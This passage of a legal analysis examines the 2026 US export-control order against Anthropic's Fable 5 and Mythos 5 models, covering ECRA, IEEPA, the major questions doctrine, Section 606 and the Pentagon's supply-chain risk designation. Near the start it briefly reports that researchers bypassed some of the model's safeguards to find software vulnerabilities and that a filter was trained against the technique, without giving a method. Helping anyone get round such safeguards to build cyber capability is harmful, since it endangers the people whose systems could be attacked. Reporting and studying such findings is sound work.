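The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and export controls were a last resort. Lutnick's letter gave a related reason, that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

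Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood a minor finding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as simple and already known. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

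These tests are good evidence that the reported bypass gave an attacker little new help, but weaker evidence about the risk of releasing Fable 5 at all. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so keeping those abilities from the public depends on Fable 5's safeguards. No tester had found a way to switch off the safeguards broadly, but Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

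*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) argues that Anthropic and the government were applying different tests. Anthropic asked whether the model gave an adversary anything that other models did not. The government may have asked only whether the model had a dangerous ability, and nearly every frontier model would fail that test. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the broader test, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. It is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to track what every other model can do.

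ECRA gives some support to Anthropic's test. Its statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), says that controls by one country are generally less effective when an item is widely available from foreign sources. But the same statement lists the disruption of critical infrastructure among the dangers that export controls should address, and a model that is good at hacking could clearly contribute to such disruption.

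### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS usually imposes a control by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately and binds only that company, and BIS does not normally publish the letter. ECRA expressly provides for individual notices of this kind.

BIS had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), those letters typically covered particular buyers who might be involved in weapons programmes, and BIS often followed them with broader public restrictions. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign buyer in every country.

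The order formally imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) describes how Anthropic could have applied for a licence through BIS's online system. But the company said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and it could hardly have sought approval for each foreign user. The order had no end date and would have lasted until BIS revised or rescinded it.

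Lutnick applied the requirement to two models by name. He did not set a compute threshold or publish a list of dangerous abilities, so other developers could not tell whether their own models might be next.

### Whether a model is "technology"

ECRA lets the department control exports of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. The definition of technology covers information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and it had already left the status of model weights unsettled. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that someone needs Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

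The government could reply that the statute's definition begins with "includes" and so may cover other kinds of information. It could also point out that the EAR list "models" among the forms technology can take, but this argument is weak because the word has been in the regulations since at least 1996 and could not have referred to anything like Fable 5.

"Software" is a more natural description of a system that runs on a computer, but it would cause trouble for the half of the order that dealt with people inside the United States. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an American company shows a secret chip design to an Indian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to India. (Citizens, permanent residents and some refugees are not foreign persons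 under ECRA.)

The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An American company can therefore give a foreigner in Boston a finished program without making a deemed export. If a model is software in this finished form, letting a foreigner use it there should not be a deemed export either.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export control law, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might stop some of the researchers who could fix the problem from working on it. Lutnick's exemption on 26 June allowed foreign staff to work with Mythos 5 again.

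The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software. This argument seems weak, because users of Fable 5 get answers from it, not a copy of the model that they could pass on.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even if a model is a controlled item, the department has to show that Anthropic exports it. Legion LegalTech, for example, is a Californian company that used Fable 5 to build and run software for lawyers, and some of its staff are Canadians working in Canada. When one of them sends a prompt, the model processes it on a server and returns text. ECRA defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", but the model has not moved. If the same employee worked in California, the question would be whether Anthropic had "released" the model's technology to that person.

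BIS had given companies reason to think that neither case was an export. In January 2009 a company asked BIS about renting out computing power over the internet, and BIS replied that the service was not subject to the EAR as long as the provider transferred no controlled software or technology. In 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud provider was not the exporter of its customers' data and did not need deemed export licences for foreign employees who maintained its servers.

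The third opinion deals with the case closest to a chatbot. BIS (2014) considered an online store whose customers use all of a program's features without downloading it. According to DeButts's (2014) summary, BIS concluded that letting people use controlled software only in the cloud does not export it to them. A Canadian using Fable 5 is in much the same position as a customer of that store.

A 2016 rule on the meaning of "release" supports the same conclusion. BIS explained at the time that technology is released when someone reveals it, and that a foreigner's theoretical or potential access is not enough. The Harvard essay applies this to Fable 5, whose users don't see the weights, architecture or source code, and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model.

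The government still had some arguments. Advisory opinions respond to particular facts, and Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) had warned that the first two covered only a limited range of situations. All three also predate chatbots. An online spreadsheet mostly returns the user's own data in a new form, whereas a model can supply technical knowledge the user never had. Reddie describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, not possession of a technology. A government worried about hacking has good reason to care about that access, but ECRA is written in terms of items.

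### The arguments from outputs and distillation

Rozenshtein suggests the government could get around this problem by treating the model's answers as the exports. The EAR already restrict some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a foreign user asks for help building such a tool and the model gives working instructions, the answer may be information necessary to develop a controlled item. Anthropic has certainly released the answer, because it appears on the user's screen.

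This theory is sound for some answers, but it supports a much narrower order than this one. A Canadian lawyer who asks Fable 5 to draft a motion receives nothing needed to build a weapon. The EAR also exempt published information, which would cover many answers about computer security, and they allow people to report vulnerabilities so they can be fixed. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention their outputs or say which controlled items they might help someone build.

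To justify a ban on every foreign user, the department would have to argue that it could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. As Rozenshtein recognises, that depends on how well Anthropic's filters work, which was the fact in dispute. Even if that argument succeeded, the department would be restricting answers the model had not yet given, and BIS's 2016 rule treats potential access as less than a release.

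The government could also argue that a foreign laboratory can obtain a model's abilities through distillation, by training its own model on that model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Hoefer mentions a report, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

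The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR do not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export of the source. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because distillation may be far more practical than reverse engineering a large program. A stronger objection is that distillation takes many carefully chosen questions. The risk of distillation could justify limits on bulk use or checks on suspicious accounts, but it gives little reason to restrict a handful of Canadians writing legal software.

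### Interim controls under section 4817

Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order. One was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which deals with "emerging and foundational technologies". Congress wrote it because new technologies can become militarily important before anyone has put them on a control list. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president must run a regular process in which several departments identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". The departments must draw on several sources of information, consider how controls would affect domestic research, and allow public comment.

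The Commerce Department then controls the technologies that this process has identified. It may use interim controls, and the section gives an "is informed" letter as an example, so Lutnick chose a tool that Congress had approved. But the power covers only technology "identified" through that process, and there is no public sign that the departments had identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or models like them.

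The government's best argument is that an interim control would be of little use if the department had to finish months of consultation first. Officials may also have done some of the work earlier. In November 2018 BIS asked for public comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But that request concerned AI in general and came before large language models were in wide use, so it is very different from a finding about two products. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) interprets the new law as requiring a "regular order process" involving several agencies.

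Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses models.

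Kessler was right that an "is informed" letter does not need the sign-offs that a licence application does. But section 4817 requires a different interagency process to identify the technology in the first place. If that process did not happen, his answer helps critics of the order more than it helps the department, at least on this ground.

Section 4817 also does not allow controls on "informational materials" that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from sanctions, such as books and films. Legion argued in court that Fable 5 and its outputs are protected too.

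### Section 744.22 and military intelligence

Lutnick's other ground, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, required no earlier identification. It lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR because of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence will end up using it. BIS created this control in 2021. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, it applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and to a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. It covers the intelligence branches of their armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, even when they operate abroad.

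The section would fit an order blocking access by the GRU well, provided that access is an export at all. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

The government's best answer rests on the word "diversion." Chinese buyers have obtained restricted chips through companies in other countries, and opening an account under a false name is much easier than smuggling a server. An officer in Beijing could use Fable 5 through a Canadian company's account. The department could argue that if Anthropic cannot tell who is using an account, every foreign account carries some risk of diversion.

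This argument has no natural limit. Almost any online product could reach a hostile intelligence agency through a false account, so the list of countries in the section would stop mattering. The section also refers to "specific exports", which is hard to reconcile with an order covering everyone outside the United States and many people inside it. The argument also doesn't explain why American accounts were safe, since a foreign spy can just as easily pretend to be American.

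BIS must also review licence applications under the section with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for a shipment that might go to the GRU, but much less for Legion's Canadian staff, who would have had to overcome a rule written for enemy intelligence services to keep using an AI model at work.

Section 4817 could support a worldwide control, but only on technology the government had properly identified. Section 744.22 requires no such identification, but it applies to particular military users. Citing both in one letter does not obviously give the department a power that neither provides alone. Both also depend on the disputed claim that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

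### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill on that question, the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in late June. The bill would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items as well as exports of them. The original worry was mainly about Chinese companies renting chips in foreign data centres.

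If the bill became law, Anthropic could no longer argue that Fable 5 had never left its servers. The department would still need to show that the model was a controlled item and that there was a valid reason to restrict it. A restriction based on section 744.22, for example, would have to relate to military intelligence in the listed countries.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. Congress would have little reason to grant a power the bureau already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt, and courts give limited weight to bills only one chamber has passed.

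BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres also suggests that the bureau was not confident that remote use was itself an export. If it had been, the rule would have had less need to work through chip licences. But renting a chip is different from questioning a model, so BIS could still defend the June order by arguing that a model's answers convey technology.

### What a court could have reviewed

Section 4821 of ECRA exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review, so a court could not have struck down the order merely because it was poorly reasoned. In most other areas of regulation, Anthropic could have brought a promising lawsuit arguing that the order was arbitrary, citing its own tests of other models and the advisory opinions that cloud companies had relied on for up to 17 years.

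The remaining claims are that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, for instance by restricting speech or failing to give fair notice. A company can also ignore the order and raise these arguments when the government tries to punish it, but few companies would take that risk, because violating ECRA can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

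The argument about exceeding statutory powers is hard to win. The department had put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on its Entity List over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights abuses. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, holding that such a claim succeeds only if the department has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

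That standard changes which objections to the Anthropic order are most useful. Lawyers concentrated on whether access to a model is an export, and the department's reading looks weaker than its critics' on that question. But much of the critics' case relies on BIS's regulations and past opinions, and a judge might conclude that the statute's broad definition of "export" does not clearly rule out the department's reading. The objection about the missing identification process could be easier to argue, because section 4817 specifies the steps that must come first. A judge would still have to decide whether those steps amount to a clear prohibition on acting without them.

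The national security context would have helped the government on factual questions. Judges rarely second-guess officials' predictions about what a foreign intelligence agency might do, and a court would probably not have decided which side's account of the safeguards was right. It would have been less willing to defer to the government on the meaning of the law, since the Supreme Court now expects judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Courts are also reluctant to accept an agency's new reading of its own regulations when that reading takes companies by surprise.

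### Congress's questions and the Legion suit

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with 12 questions. According to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked what other authorities he was relying on and whether he had followed the interagency and public process in section 4817. They also asked for the factual basis for the risk of use by military intelligence, whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They requested a reply by 26 June.

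That day, Lutnick partly relaxed the order, and OpenAI said it was limiting the release of its next model at the government's request. Testifying three weeks later, Kessler addressed the question about interagency review but declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. He also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

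Ten days before the order, the president had set up a voluntary review by executive order and disclaimed a compulsory one. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* called the export control order that compulsory review. But Anthropic never sued over the order and chose to negotiate. It had said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute, and an agreement could restore its business within weeks, which a lawsuit might not have done.

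Legion sued instead, on 23 June, in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement while the case was pending. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what ECRA allows. In its complaint, quoted by TechSpot, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

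Being a customer made Legion a less than ideal challenger. Lutnick had addressed the order to Anthropic, and Anthropic had decided to cut off Americans along with everyone else, so the government could have argued that part of Legion's loss came from Anthropic's decision rather than the order. Legion's Canadian employees gave it a better claim, because the order applied to them directly.

The case ended before a judge considered any of this. Legion dropped it after the department lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Courts normally dismiss a dispute once the challenged order is gone, but they make exceptions when the government could easily repeat the order or when such orders tend to expire before a judge can rule. Legion could have invoked both exceptions, since Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose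 the controls and they had lasted 18 days.

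## Emergency economic powers and the Supreme Court's demand for clear authorization

Lutnick based his order to Anthropic on ECRA and did not cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. IEEPA covers many kinds of dealings with foreigners, so the government could have used it without proving that answering a prompt is an export. But in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA did not authorize President Trump's tariffs. Three of the six also relied on a principle that could defeat an attempt to license AI models under an old statute.

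### What IEEPA allows

Before using IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency and find that the country's security, foreign relations or economy faces an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

These conditions seldom stop a president. Since 1990, presidents have declared about 1.5 new emergencies a year under IEEPA, and dozens are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis. In the tariff case, the administration argued that courts could not review a declaration. Congress can end an emergency by passing a law, but the president can veto it.

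A third condition, which matters more for AI, is that IEEPA applies only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", and to transactions involving such property. A Canadian law firm's subscription with Anthropic probably meets this condition, but it is hard to find any foreign interest in an American hospital's subscription. The government could point to a developer's foreign shareholders, but shareholders don't ordinarily own a company's products, and this argument would extend IEEPA to the domestic business of almost every large American company.

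Where the conditions are met, IEEPA gives the president nine powers, including to "investigate", "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", which may be exercised through licences. These powers cover importing, exporting, using, transferring or dealing in the property, so an order against serving foreign customers would not depend on whether the model had crossed a border. The Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. However, the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

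### The Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, also bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict imports or exports of "informational materials", even indirectly. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds, in any format. The exclusion has exceptions for espionage and for some material under other export controls. Export control law mostly lacks such an exclusion, although section 4817 of ECRA incorporates this one.

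The exclusion helped defeat Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020. Two federal judges blocked the IEEPA restrictions, partly because the videos users exchanged were informational materials. Congress later passed a statute aimed at TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

According to Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its outputs are arguably informational materials too. The Treasury could reply by pointing to its sanctions rules, which protect only material that already exists when the transaction takes place. A finished file of model weights would meet that test, but a chatbot's answer would not, because the model writes it after the customer asks. This result is odd, since an answer in plain English is much more like a book or a news report than a file of a trillion numbers is.

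### Executive Order 13873

Trump signed Executive Order 13873 in May 2019, when American officials were worried about Chinese telecommunications equipment. The order declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in information and communications technology. It lets the Commerce Department block transactions in technology that comes from companies under an adversary's control or jurisdiction and poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

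BIS used this power in June 2024 to ban American sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. In January 2025 it issued a rule against certain Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Both actions fit IEEPA well because foreign companies supplied the products and the suspected threat came from those companies' governments. The department could make a similar case against a Chinese chatbot that collected American hospitals' data, though its maker would probably invoke the Berman Amendment, as TikTok did.

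The order is a poor basis for restricting an American model. Harvard Law Review calls relying on it even shakier than relying on the export regulations, because the order was meant for imports and requires officials to decide which countries or people are adversaries. An American company made Fable 5, and many of its foreign customers were in friendly countries. A president could declare a new emergency and write a new order for exports, which IEEPA mentions alongside imports, but that order would still require a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property.

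Treasury has already used IEEPA to issue a rule with a training compute threshold. The rule, which took effect in January 2025, barred Americans from investing in certain Chinese AI developers, including those building a system trained with more than 10^25 operations. The prohibition depended on the capability of the Chinese company's model and did not restrict any American model.

### The ruling on tariffs

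In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to tax imports from almost every country. He set a minimum tariff of 10% for all trading partners, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Seven small businesses and 12 states sued. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

The government relied on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation", separated by 16 others. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, concluded that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. When Congress lets a president set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the tariffs' size or duration. The government could not name any statute in which "regulate" included taxation. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission can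 regulate share trading but cannot tax it. Roberts added that the government's reading would make part of IEEPA unconstitutional, because "regulate" also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

This reasoning barely weakens the case for an order barring developers from serving foreign customers. Such an order raises no revenue, and IEEPA expressly lets the president "prohibit" exports and other transactions. Roberts treated prohibitions as a normal use of the Act, citing a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. He also declined to define the outer limits of "regulate", so the word could support milder conditions, such as a safety test before a developer sells access abroad, though a fee on each foreign sale would be much harder to defend.

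### The major questions doctrine

Roberts also rejected the tariffs based on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to be clear when it grants very large powers. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him in this reasoning.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to base pollution limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." The agency decided that the best system included shifting electricity production from coal to cleaner sources across the country. The Supreme Court accepted that the words could have this meaning but doubted that Congress would hand over such a large decision in such vague language. It later used similar reasoning to stop President Biden from cancelling $430 billion in student loans.

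Judges look at whether anyone has used the statute this way before and how the government used to interpret it. They also consider whether the agency has relevant expertise and whether its argument depends on vague or minor wording. None of these factors is decisive. In 2000 the FDA lost a case over whether it could regulate tobacco, even though the statute defined a drug broadly enough to include nicotine.

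Barrett treats the major questions doctrine as a common-sense way to interpret instructions. In her example, a parent gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them on a two-day trip to an amusement park, with a night in a hotel. The children have fun, but the parent probably didn't authorize such a trip. Gorsuch prefers a stricter rule that protects Congress's constitutional role by requiring it to grant extraordinary powers clearly. In a case about AI, Barrett might accept indirect evidence that Congress wanted an agency to control dangerous models, while Gorsuch would want a plain statement in the law.

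The nine justices divided in *Learning Resources* as follows:

| Justices | Did IEEPA allow the tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Barrett | No | It applied, and the government failed to meet it |
| Gorsuch | No | It applied, but may be weaker where the president has overlapping constitutional powers |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The Court did not need it, because ordinary interpretation gave the same answer |
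| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It does not apply to foreign affairs, and IEEPA was clear enough anyway |

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that she would consult the congressional reports behind IEEPA. Because only three justices applied the major questions doctrine, the Court has not settled whether it covers foreign affairs statutes.

### The end of deference to agencies

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), under which judges had deferred to agencies on unclear statutes. The case began when herring fishermen objected to paying for the observers that the government required on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not clearly make these fishermen pay for them.

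Judges can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, especially if the agency has long held the same view. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, although judges decide how far it extends. Otherwise, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and under the major questions doctrine they require clear authorization from Congress if the agency claims a very large power.

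After this change, for example, a judge would not have to accept the Treasury's view that the Berman Amendment's exclusion protects only material that already exists. The judge could decide that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too.

Agencies might keep more influence over the meaning of their own rules. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports on a dispute over whether trial courts should defer to the US Sentencing Commission's interpretation of federal sentencing guidelines. Gorsuch worried that requiring this could put a "pretty big hole" in the Court's rejection of deference, but his colleagues seemed less concerned. BIS would benefit if courts similarly deferred to its interpretation of terms in the export regulations, such as "release".

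### A rule requiring approval before release

Suppose the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring developers to get its approval before releasing any model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The rule would cover releases to Americans as well as foreigners, and the department would cite both ECRA and IEEPA.

Neither statute is a natural basis for the domestic half of this rule, because ECRA covers exports and IEEPA requires a foreign interest. The department could argue that releasing a dangerous model in the United States inevitably gives foreigners access to it. That argument would turn two laws about foreign dealings into a licensing system for American software, and after *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to defer to it.

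The major questions doctrine would further weaken the department's position. The rule would decide whether companies could sell products that hundreds of millions of people might use, and no administration has used either statute to approve software for domestic release. Even Biden's AI order only required reports. The department has an office that tests AI models, which would count in its favour, but the FDA also had relevant expertise when it lost the tobacco case.

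Mark and Scher rely partly on this doctrine when they conclude that Congress must act before agencies can run an approval system. They accept that emergency powers might justify restricting AI in a true emergency, but an approval system is meant to work long before an emergency begins. LawAI ranked IEEPA among the more promising existing laws in its 2024 survey.

*Learning Resources* has since weakened the case for relying on emergency powers. The government argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, which exist to let presidents respond to the unexpected. Roberts rejected this argument, partly because a president who gains power by declaring emergencies has a reason to declare more of them. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) describes a compulsory federal review of AI models under IEEPA as a stretch that courts would probably not accept.

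### The claimed exception for national security

Kavanaugh made the fullest argument for the government in his *Learning Resources* dissent, which Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined. He wrote that the Supreme Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. In his view, Congress deliberately gives presidents broad powers over foreign affairs because it cannot predict every threat, so judges should not require unusually specific wording. He had made the same argument about national security in a 2025 concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. He also thought foreign affairs statutes should be exempt from the doctrine even when a measure has large effects at home, as most foreign policy does.

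Roberts rejected the exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. He left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs. A future administration could argue that keeping a dangerous model from a foreign army is closer to the president's own responsibilities than setting a tax is.

Gorsuch would accept a narrower exception. He agrees that the doctrine does not apply when presidents use only their own constitutional powers, and that it may be weaker where those powers overlap with Congress's, as in military matters. But he thinks a foreign policy purpose is not enough. Climate change and pandemics are international problems too, and the Court has applied the doctrine to domestic rules that addressed them. The same objection applies to AI, because almost any rule about a powerful model could have a foreign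 policy purpose.

Kavanaugh relied partly on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), which upheld a ban on arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay while they were at war. Gorsuch replied that the statute in that case covered one class of goods and two countries, and required the president to find that a ban might help restore peace. An order banning the sale of a particular model to a few hostile armed forces would resemble that ban, but an approval system for every powerful model would not.

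A rule that covered only foreign customers could plausibly win the five votes the government needs. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would be inclined to read IEEPA broadly. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson rejected the tariffs because IEEPA does not mention them, but the law does mention prohibiting exports. As Gorsuch pointed out, Kagan and Sotomayor had read broad regulatory statutes generously in four earlier dissents. The government would still need to prove a foreign threat and show that the Berman Amendment does not bar the rule.

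The exception would help the domestic half of the rule much less, because ECRA and IEEPA concern foreign dealings whether or not the major questions doctrine applies. Thomas might also be a less reliable vote. In a separate dissent, he argued that Congress can freely delegate most of its powers, but not the power to set rules for depriving people of life, liberty or property. A rule that punished an American developer for serving American customers would come much closer to that limit than a tariff does.

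The Defense Production Act does apply to domestic companies, and its connection to national defence might bring it within Kavanaugh's exception. The government would then not need to point to especially clear wording, but it would still have to answer the objection that the Act is about supplying scarce goods.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models would be especially hard to control with emergency economic powers. Thorlin attributes the government's limited options to a series of Supreme Court rulings, and the statutes add further obstacles. A developer who posts weights publicly may have no foreign customer, contract or payment, so it is unclear what foreign property IEEPA would cover. Published weights are also a finished file, so the Berman Amendment more plausibly covers them than a chatbot's future answers.

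The Bureau of Industry and Security could try to repeal its exemption for published technology and use the Export Control Reform Act instead of emergency powers. But reversing a long-standing policy to control a new industry is the kind of change for which judges ask for clear authorization from Congress. The government would also have to prepare for a First Amendment challenge.

Sanctions on a foreign developer would have a firmer legal basis. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes a week in summer 2026 when the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distillation and the Treasury threatened sanctions. Seventy-seven companies and organisations eventually signed a letter asking the government to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models. Under IEEPA, the Treasury could forbid Americans to pay a Chinese developer or buy its cloud services,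 because the company and its property are foreign. It would find it much harder to stop Americans from using weights they had already downloaded.

### Section 606 of the Communications Act

Another emergency power, Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934, lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control. Unlike IEEPA, it does not require a foreign interest in the property, so it could apply to an American company serving American customers.

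Section 606(c) allows the president to suspend the rules for radio stations and shut the stations down after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. Congress extended the power in 1951 to other devices that emit electromagnetic radiation because it feared that enemy aircraft or missiles could navigate by their signals. Computers emit some radiation, but the president may shut down such a device only if it is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, which a rack of AI chips is not.

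Section 606(d) covers communication by wire, so it fits a data centre better, since a data centre depends on cables to reach its customers. But the president must first proclaim a war or threat of war involving the United States, and the power expires no later than six months after that danger ends. The statute defines wire communication to include equipment and services "incidental to" sending messages. A president could argue that this includes the servers behind a chatbot. A developer could reply that the servers mainly compute answers, and that Congress was thinking of telephone exchanges.

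LawAI puts section 606(c) of the Communications Act among the less promising existing powers, and Ball and Frazier expect courts to reject the Act as a basis for compulsory review of AI models. A president could most plausibly use the section to cut a data centre's connections temporarily during a war or a severe cyberattack. Section 606 has no process for testing a model or approving its release. During a shutdown, a developer could keep training its next model offline, and people who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep running it.

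## The Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, which govern what the government buys. A federal judge in California found one designation unlawful in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. No court ruled on the other two measures from that year, the threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and the later export control order.

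### The contract dispute and the three actions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use that applied to the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For most of that time, officials did not treat these limits as a security problem, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

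That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Amodei publicly refused the day before.

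Three actions followed:

- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out.
- About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
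- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. He issued a parallel designation under section 4713 of title 41.

Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began ending their use of Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under section 4713 can be brought only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

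### What section 3252 allows

Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that attackers could reach military computer systems through a global supply chain. Under the law, a supply chain risk is the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. A foreign-made router with a hidden back door would be a typical example. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions said the threat came from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Lawfare reported that no court had interpreted either statute before, and that no American company was known to have been designated.

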